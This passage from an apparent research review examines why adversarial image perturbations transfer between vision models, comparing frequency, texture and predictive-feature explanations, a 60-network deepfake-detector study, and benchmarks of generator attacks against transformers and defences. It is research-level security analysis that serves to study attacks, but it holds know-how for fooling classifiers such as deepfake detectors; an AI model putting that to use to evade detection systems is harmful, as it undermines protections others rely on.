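| Birds, cars and aircraft | 90.9% | 63.2% | 71.7% | 69% |
| SVHN | 96.0% | 90.4% | 90.7% | 95% |

Fine detail accounted for most of the damage on the CIFAR datasets, about a third of it on birds, cars and aircraft, and almost none on house numbers. The blur also makes the perturbation smaller and softens the picture, so these shares probably overstate the role of high frequencies. FACL gained about 7 points over plain BIA by manipulating frequency components in training, which is further evidence that frequency plays some part.

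The frequencies that matter also differ between networks. For a small perturbation, the change in loss is approximately

$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\approx\langle\nabla_x L,\ \delta\rangle=\langle\mathcal{F}(\nabla_x L),\ \mathcal{F}(\delta)\rangle$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform, scaled so that it preserves lengths and angles. A wave can therefore raise the loss only as far as the gradient contains the same wave. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, used the transformed gradient as their measure of sensitivity and found that it depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A network trained on X-rays need not share the sensitivities of one trained on photographs.

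We also can't predict how a network will respond from frequency content alone. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on random noise with the same average spectrum as fog. At the strongest fog setting, its accuracy was 46%, compared with 74% for an ordinary network. The response must depend on how the frequency components line up as well as how strong each one is.

### Texture

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues argued that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and that relying more on shape improves accuracy and robustness. Yin and colleagues summarise the idea as saying that local texture statistics are enough for high accuracy on natural photographs, but small disturbances easily distort them. Their filtering experiment supports the first claim, since ImageNet classifiers trained and tested only on fine detail that is nearly invisible to people still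 reached more than 50% accuracy.

If transfer works by disturbing texture, several of the earlier results are easy to understand:

- Paintings are full of brushwork, so a generator trained on them can learn which textures the surrogate responds to. Such generators did transfer well.
- Chest X-rays are smooth and grey, and generators trained on them were much weaker.
- A digit is defined by its strokes, and the house-number classifier lost only about 6 to 10 points under BIA, depending on the surrogate. Blurring made almost no difference to the little damage that CDA did to it.

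Other results fit the texture explanation less well. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, comics produced a stronger attack on ResNet-152 than paintings did, although comics often have flat areas of colour inside drawn outlines. Even though STL-10 consists of ordinary photographs of objects, its classifier lost only about 8 points of accuracy under BIA. X-rays may also produce weak attacks because they lack variety in general, not only texture.

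The perturbations offer some support, since Nakka and Alahi found that LTP covered every picture with similar circles. Wu and colleagues came closer to a test by building dSVA from two surrogates, DINO and MAE. Earlier comparisons had found that DINO captures overall shape and structure, while MAE captures more local texture. Wu and colleagues attacked each surrogate alone and then both together. The table shows the attacks' average fooling rates on ImageNet victims at a budget of 10. The MLP-Mixer uses neither convolution nor attention.

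| Victims | DINO only | MAE only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six convolutional networks | 78.8% | 83.4% | 91.7% |
| Five transformers | 45.9% | 48.1% | 63.6% |
| MLP-Mixer | 78.8% | 56.6% | 85.4% |

The texture-oriented attack was slightly better against convolutional networks, but most of its lead came from ResNet-50 (78.1% against 57.6%) and VGG-16. The two attacks were within 5 points on the other four networks. The combined attack, which adds a surrogate that attends to shape, was clearly the strongest in every group. That surrogate should have helped little if texture were the main reason for transfer. The test is indirect, because Wu and colleagues did not measure how much texture or structure each perturbation disturbed, and the two attacks used different internal parts of their surrogates.

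### Predictive but fragile features

The three explanations so far treat a perturbation as a disturbance. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes instead that it carries information. The paper argues that datasets contain non-robust features, which are patterns that are "highly predictive, yet brittle" and that people cannot interpret. Training a network only for accuracy does nothing to stop it from using them.

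An invented example shows the mechanism. In a set of cat and dog photographs, let $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A faint pattern $f$ is +4 in every cat picture and −4 in every dog picture. The animal's outline gives a strong signal $s$ of +60 for cats and −60 for dogs, but the sign is wrong in 5% of pictures. The table gives the averages of $yf$ and $ys$ before and after the worst change that moves each signal by at most 10.

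| Signal | Unaltered | After the worst perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | 4 | −6 |
| Outline | 54 | 44 |

A feature $f$ is predictive if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive, where $y = \pm 1$ is the label of image $x$, and fragile if the average of $\min_{\delta} y f(x+\delta)$ is negative, where $\delta$ ranges over the allowed perturbations. Suppose a network that relies on a faint pattern in a set of photographs classifies every unaltered photograph correctly, while one that relies on the object's outline gets 5% wrong. Two networks trained separately on these photographs would both tend to learn the pattern, so one perturbation that alters it would mislead both.

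This explains transfer between classifiers for the same dataset well. Explaining transfer to other datasets requires a further assumption, because a pattern that separates cats from dogs has no obvious use in a classifier of aircraft. Transfer should therefore weaken as the datasets become less similar, which is consistent with the poor results on house numbers and with X-ray surrogates. We would expect the same weakening if transfer came from shared early features.

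If a perturbation contains real features of a class, other networks should recognise that class in it. Zhang, Benz and colleagues came close to this view, reporting that a universal perturbation behaves as a feature in its own right when it outweighs the photograph. Their transfer tests only partly support this. On unrelated architectures, a perturbation targeting "sea lion" changed many labels, but rarely to "sea lion".

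Liu, Chen and colleagues found that a fifth network assigned the chosen label far more often to images perturbed using four surrogate networks together than to images perturbed using only one. This would be expected if a single surrogate's perturbation mixes patterns from the data with peculiarities of that network, and optimising over several networks keeps mainly the patterns from the data.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether non-robust features, which help classifiers trained on labels, are also useful in three kinds of training that need no labels: contrastive learning (as with DINO), masked image modelling (as with MAE) and diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. They were of little use in any of the three, while robust and natural features remained useful. The paper therefore describes non-robust features as shortcuts specific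 to one way of training. Encoders trained without labels on robust features were still mostly vulnerable to strong attacks, so non-robust features in the data cannot be the only cause of vulnerability.

Perturbations do pass between networks trained in different ways, which should be rare if transfer depended on such shortcuts. The dSVA perturbations, made on DINO and MAE, fooled classifiers trained with labels, and a GD-UAP pattern made on an ImageNet classifier lowered the accuracy of CLIP models, which learned from captions. These results and those of Li and colleagues can both be right, because Li and colleagues measured whether features are useful, not whether attacks transfer, and a pattern may disturb a network even if it would not have helped the network learn.

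### A controlled comparison of 60 networks

Most of this evidence comes from comparing networks that differ in several ways at once. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) varied the differences systematically by training 60 classifiers to tell genuine face images from manipulated ones. They trained one for each combination of six backbones (three convolutional and three transformer), two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four types.

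They used each detector to perturb 2,000 manipulated images with a budget of 8, then tested the results on the other 59 detectors. An attack succeeds if a detector that had recognised an image as manipulated accepts the perturbed version as genuine. They used AutoAttack, which combines several standard attacks, and CW-EOT, which averages its gradient over small random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. The table shows by how many percentage points transfer success rose when surrogate and victim shared one property, with their other measured properties held fixed.

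| Shared property | AutoAttack | CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Same pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Same type of training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Same architecture family, different backbone | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All eight effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. AutoAttack succeeded on 7.2% of images and CW-EOT on 19.5%, averaged over all pairs of different detectors.

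The explanations based on data (shared features and predictive patterns) fit the CW-EOT results well, since common training data added 19 points. AutoAttack's results depended mostly on the backbone, which none of the four explanations predicts. Mamede and colleagues suggest that networks with the same backbone may draw similar boundaries around each image, and that common data may lead different architectures to learn overlapping features. They also suggest that each attack exploits one of these similarities more than the other. This is a conjecture, since they did not measure gradients or features.

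CW-EOT's method is also relevant to the frequency explanation. It averages over random shifts, which should suppress the finest patterns because shifting a pattern of alternating pixels by one position reverses its sign. CW-EOT's perturbations, which transferred more widely, therefore probably contained less high-frequency detail. The attack also pushed each image a fixed margin past the surrogate's decision threshold, which could account for some of its lead.

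Overlap in the training images did not guarantee transfer. Detectors trained on all four manipulations had seen all the training data used for each specialist. Under CW-EOT, the average transfer success rate between these detectors and three types of specialist was 24% to 34%, but for specialists in edited faces it was only 13% to 14%. Each configuration was trained only once. Every detector also did the same task on face images, so the study covers much smaller differences than those between photographs and X-rays.

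### Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

| Experiment | What the outcome would show | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| Attack each layer in turn, against victims trained from random weights on other kinds of image | If shallow layers still transfer best, shared early features do not depend on inherited weights | Zhang and colleagues compared layers, but their bird, car and aircraft victims probably began from ImageNet weights. Bortsova and colleagues trained medical victims from scratch, but attacked only the surrogate's output |
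| Confine perturbations of equal length to one band of frequencies and test each band across datasets | If one band carries most of the transfer on every dataset, the frequency explanation gains support | Yin and colleagues tested single waves made without a surrogate. The blurred version of CDA changes the perturbation's size as well as its frequencies |
| Train two victims that differ only in how much they rely on shape, and attack both with the same images | The victim that relies on shape should resist if texture is the main cause | Wu and colleagues varied the surrogate's tendency, not the victim's |
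| Record which wrong label each victim gives | Agreement would favour predictive patterns, and scattered errors would favour plain disturbance | Zhang, Benz and colleagues did this for one universal pattern within ImageNet. Inkawhich and colleagues aimed at corresponding classes across different label spaces |
| Train networks on the same pictures with and without labels, then attack each kind with the other | Equal transfer in both directions would count against shortcuts tied to one way of training | Li and colleagues compared how useful the features are. dSVA covers only attacks from label-free surrogates on ordinary classifiers |

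Several of these experiments could use the grid of Mamede and colleagues. Replacing its manipulation types with photographs, X-rays and digits, and adding networks without pretraining, would separate the effect of the images from that of pretrained weights. Attacking a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of each surrogate would then show whether the best layer to attack depends on the distance between datasets, as BIA's results with ResNet-152 suggest.

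## How much of the reported success survives stricter tests?

Attacks trained on ImageNet keep most of their success against ordinary convolutional networks but lose much of it against vision transformers. Most have almost no success against a network trained to withstand attacks. Claims that the attacker knew nothing about the victim network also need qualifying, because the bird, car and aircraft classifiers in the standard test were very probably pretrained on ImageNet.

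### Did the attacker really know nothing about the victims?

Zhang and colleagues' nine victim models for birds, cars and aircraft were all trained with one method, DCL. *Destruction and Construction Learning for Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2019) adds a second stream to a standard classifier that scrambles the picture and learns to restore it. This teaches the network to use small parts of an object, such as a wing bar. DCL would work with any starting weights, but the bird collection has only about 6,000 training photographs, roughly 30 per species, so a large network starting from random weights would be unlikely to reach 87% accuracy on the 200 species.

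The attack results support the same conclusion. The table shows the share of each victim's original accuracy that plain BIA removed at a budget of 10, calculated from accuracies reported by Zhang and colleagues. The first four victims are ResNet-50s.

| Victim | VGG-16 surrogate | DenseNet-169 surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 66% | 91% |
| Aircraft ResNet-50 | 69% | 91% |
| Bird ResNet-50 | 63% | 75% |
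| Car ResNet-50 | 58% | 90% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39% | 23% |
| STL-10 | 10% | 10% |
| SVHN | 6% | 10% |

The generators did about as much damage to an aircraft classifier as to the ImageNet ResNet-50, as one would expect if the aircraft classifier had kept most of its ImageNet features. The STL-10 classifier lost only a tenth of its accuracy, even though STL-10's everyday objects are closer to ImageNet's subjects than aircraft variants are. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining, because the small-image classifiers also differ in architecture and image size. Zhang and colleagues took those classifiers from a public GitHub collection and do not state their starting weights.

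Tests on victim networks trained from scratch give mixed results. Minagi and colleagues found that medical networks trained this way resisted patterns made from photographs better than pretrained networks did on skin images and X-rays, but not on OCT scans. Wei and colleagues attacked video networks that they report training from scratch on Kinetics-400, and these networks misclassified about three quarters of the altered clips at a perturbation budget of 16. Transfer therefore does not require shared pretraining, although shared pretraining probably explains part of the success on birds, cars and aircraft.

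The experiments by Zhang and colleagues support the conclusion that secrecy about the data and the final model gives little protection to an owner who started from public weights. This is narrower than their own conclusion, that a deployed model is unsafe even if its owner leaks nothing. If the victim was built from an ImageNet classifier, an attacker with any ImageNet classifier has a related model. The two need not share weights, because different architectures can learn similar features from ImageNet, as the medical experiments suggested.

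This narrower conclusion still matters in practice because developers with few labelled images usually start from a public network, as Finlayson and colleagues observed in medicine. An attacker can guess this without any leak. The attack on models adapted from Segment Anything worked because those models also started from a public network. A benchmark that includes only victims trained from random weights would understate the risk to such systems.

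A model's owner can test for this directly because they know where its weights came from. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (Cox and Bunzel, 2025) proposes attacking a model from several surrogates, some similar to it and some not. It measures similarity by centered kernel alignment, which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two networks group the same inputs. Most pairs of convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57, so the paper suggests treating surrogates as similar above about 0.55 and dissimilar below 0.35. The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally.

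### Transformers as victims

Most papers on generators test them on a handful of convolutional networks. Nakka and Alahi tested five generators, all trained on VGG-16 with a budget of 10, on 41 ImageNet classifiers. The table gives average fooling rates with one try per image.

| Attack | 16 convolutional networks | 18 hybrid or efficient networks | 7 transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 59.2% | 27.2% | 16.0% |
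| CDA | 60.9% | 34.2% | 17.9% |
| BIA | 64.8% | 32.7% | 18.9% |
| LTP | 71.5% | 35.4% | 15.5% |
| NAT | 84.0% | 53.6% | 25.0% |

Among the four older attacks, LTP was the strongest on convolutional networks and the weakest on transformers, so a ranking based on convolutional networks does not carry over to transformers. Nakka and Alahi report no noise baseline. In other experiments at the same perturbation budget, random noise changed 8% to 24% of convolutional classifiers' predicted labels, depending on the network and the kind of noise. If transformers are similarly sensitive, the older attacks do little better than noise on them.

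### One protocol for seven generators

Wang and colleagues compared seven attacks that they class as generation-based, using the same 1,000 photographs and a perturbation budget of 16. The 13 victims were four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. Two of the defences, NRP and DiffPure, are designed to remove the perturbation before the image is classified. NRP uses a network trained to do this, while DiffPure adds noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation.

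GE-AdvGAN edits the gradients that train its generator, ADA also scatters the surrogate's attention, FAP concentrates on selected frequencies, and DiffAttack builds its images with a diffusion model. For comparison, the last two rows show attacks that optimise each image separately on ResNet-50. OPS averages gradients over many random changes to the input and the network.

| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | Adversarially trained | NRP | DiffPure | All 13 |
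|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.2% | 78.9% | 41.1% | 69.8% | 26.0% | 75.1% |
| CDA | 97.7% | 60.8% | 42.1% | 70.8% | 32.5% | 69.6% |
| dSVA | 84.5% | 53.0% | 42.5% | 15.3% | 46.9% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 82.1% | 23.8% | 41.2% | 59.8% | 45.3% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 60.5% | 41.7% | 45.7% | 59.2% | 34.3% | 48.2% |
| ADA | 79.4% | 32.2% | 38.4% | 32.2% | 26.3% | 44.1% |
| FAP | 66.3% | 26.9% | 41.8% | 66.9% | 21.4% | 42.9% |
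| Plain gradient steps | 46.9% | 12.3% | 39.7% | 42.3% | 8.7% | 27.7% |
| OPS | 99.0% | 94.8% | 60.9% | 92.5% | 88.9% | 91.2% |

In the column for the adversarially trained network, success means any misclassification, including of images that the network got wrong before the attack, and the benchmark has no row for unaltered images. The weakest and strongest generators are only 7 points apart, and plain gradient steps, which hardly transfer to anything, reach 39.7%. This network therefore probably misclassifies nearly 40% of the images without any attack, with LTP and CDA adding 1 or 2 points.

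Targeted attacks are a stricter test, because a network rarely outputs one chosen class out of 1,000 by accident. M3D, the best targeted generator in the benchmark, made ResNet-50 output the chosen class on 88.5% of images. The adversarially trained network did so on 0.2%.

CDA's original success rates on hardened victims were much higher, with a smoothed generator succeeding on about 82% of images on average. Those victims were hardened by ensemble adversarial training, a much weaker defence than training on perturbations computed against the network itself. Even against the stronger defence, OPS misled the adversarially trained network on 60.9% of images, and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking, on 70.8%. Both did far better than any generator, but OPS needs many gradient computations for every image, and Wang and colleagues caution against directly comparing attacks of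 different kinds.

### How firm is the ranking?

LTP, from 2021, still leads dSVA, from 2025, by more than 16 points. In the benchmark, several newer gradient attacks also failed to beat the older VMI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to comparisons against weak baselines.

The generators in the ranking probably did not all learn from the same surrogate. ResNet-50 is the benchmark's default, yet ADA, GE-AdvGAN and dSVA fooled it 18 to 22 points less often than they fooled VGG-16, which would be odd if they had trained against ResNet-50. dSVA learns from two transformers by design. The ranking therefore reflects both the quality of each method and the choice of surrogate, which mattered as much as the method in BIA's tests.

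The same attack can also score very differently in two studies. LTP fooled the Swin network on 94.1% of images in the benchmark and on 17.9% in Nakka and Alahi's test. For ViT, the figures were 53.5% and 11.7%. The benchmark's larger budget accounts for some of the gap, and the surrogate and the exact versions of the victims may account for the rest. dSVA fooled ResNet-50 on 81.7% of images in its own paper at a budget of 10, but on 68.0% in the benchmark, despite the larger budget of 16. Different versions of the same network may be part of the reason. Wang and colleagues note that newer public ResNet weights, trained with stronger data augmentation, are more robust, and they recommend testing on those.

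The benchmark doesn't rank BIA, and its victims are all ImageNet classifiers trained with labels, so it measures transfer between architectures, not between datasets. The CLIP models that Huang and colleagues attacked are a better guide to networks that never trained on ImageNet's labels. A pattern made on an ImageNet classifier considerably degraded the CLIP models' performance.

### What happens to the image on the way

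In most experiments, the altered image goes directly into the victim model at its required input size. Real systems resize, crop, compress and sometimes clean their inputs first.

BIA trained its generator on photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, then used it to perturb images of 32, 96 and 448 pixels a side. If the generator learned a texture that repeats every 16 pixels, the texture would repeat 14 times across a training photograph, 28 times across a 448-pixel bird picture and only twice across a 32-pixel CIFAR image, where each repeat would also cover a much larger part of the object. If a system then shrinks the bird picture to 224 pixels, the texture would repeat every 8 pixels, and the victim model may not respond to it in the same way.

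The standard test appears to avoid resizing or cropping images after the perturbation is added. The training commands that Chen, Bai and colleagues released with DCL resize each photograph to 512 pixels and crop it to 448. Zhang and colleagues list their bird, car and aircraft images at 448 pixels, and their generator's output is the same size as its input, so the perturbation apparently reached the victim models pixel for pixel. An attacker who submits an ordinary photograph would not know how it will be resized and cropped, and a similar mismatch had already weakened the flower attack on image search.

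**Scaling of pixel values.** A mismatch in normalisation may matter more than image size in some cases. With DenseNet-169 as the surrogate, BIA reduced the accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers to between 5% and 14%, but Inception-v3, which takes images of 299 pixels, kept 38.6%. Random normalisation, which varies the brightness and contrast of the surrogate's input during training, lowered Inception-v3's accuracy to 14.2%. It does not change the image size, so size was probably not the main obstacle.

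Zhang and colleagues introduced random normalisation to imitate other datasets, but it also helped on ImageNet itself. It lowered the average accuracy of seven ImageNet classifiers from 24.9% to 17.9% with VGG-16 as the surrogate. It seems to generally reduce overfitting to the surrogate, so its gains on CIFAR or SVHN are weak evidence that it closes a gap between domains.

Several studies test images whose pixel values are unrounded decimals. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files first, as an attacker would have to. Rounding hardly affects attacks with a budget of 10, since a change of 9.6 becomes 10. But it could erase the tiny perturbations in the Dense Adversary Generation experiments on detectors, because any change below 0.5 rounds back to the original value. JPG compression alters the image further, though it did not protect RetinaNet from attack.

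Purification, which cleans an image before it is classified, works unevenly. DiffPure cut LTP's success to 26.0%, but HGD, a denoising network, left it at 97.3%. HGD did hold plain gradient steps to 5.9%. Its designers trained it on images from gradient attacks, so it probably never learned to remove the patterns that generators produce. dSVA, by contrast, succeeded more often against DiffPure (46.9%) than against NRP (15.3%). A defence's success against one generator is therefore weak evidence that it will stop another.

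### Choices made after seeing the victims

An attacker in the strict setting must fix every detail in advance, but researchers often choose the layer to attack, or other settings, by how well each option works on the final victims. Zhang and colleagues compared layers this way and set the contrast range for random normalisation by the same method. The bias is probably small, since the main contrast setting changed the fine-grained average by only about 3 points. They also used the same layer of each surrogate for every dataset, even though a shallower layer of ResNet-152 worked better on the small images.

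The choice of network for ranking NAT's generators had a similarly small effect. When Nakka and Alahi ranked them using only the surrogate, VGG-16, the fine-grained victim models were still 14.6% accurate after 40 tries, about 5 points more than with the best ranking network.

Counting several tries as one attack inflates the reported success rate. On the seven transformers, NAT's fooling rate rose from 25.0% with one try to 44.9% with ten and 53.5% with forty. Random noise also scores higher with more tries. If each random pattern changed the label on 10% of images, independently of the others, at least one of ten patterns would change the label on $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of images. The true figure would be lower because real noise patterns tend to fail on the same images, but a ten-try score should still be compared with a ten-try noise baseline.

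### Differences smaller than the randomness of training

Unusually, Zhang and colleagues report how much an attack's results vary between training runs, and the spread can be larger than it was for plain BIA. Over five runs, BIA with random normalisation left the SENet-154 bird classifier with 44.8% to 49.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Adding attention to the method raised the standard deviation to 2.2 points.

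If two methods each vary by about 2 points, the difference between one run of each varies by $\sqrt{2^2+2^2}$, or 2.8 points, so a 2-point gain on one such victim can easily arise by chance. Averaging over nine victims reduces this variation less than averaging nine independent results would, because one generator attacks all nine and an unusually good training run could raise several scores together. The 20-point gap between CDA and BIA on the fine-grained victims is too large to explain this way. Later gains of 1 to 3 points, such as those from adding new terms to CLIP-guided attacks, need repeated runs to show that they are improvements.
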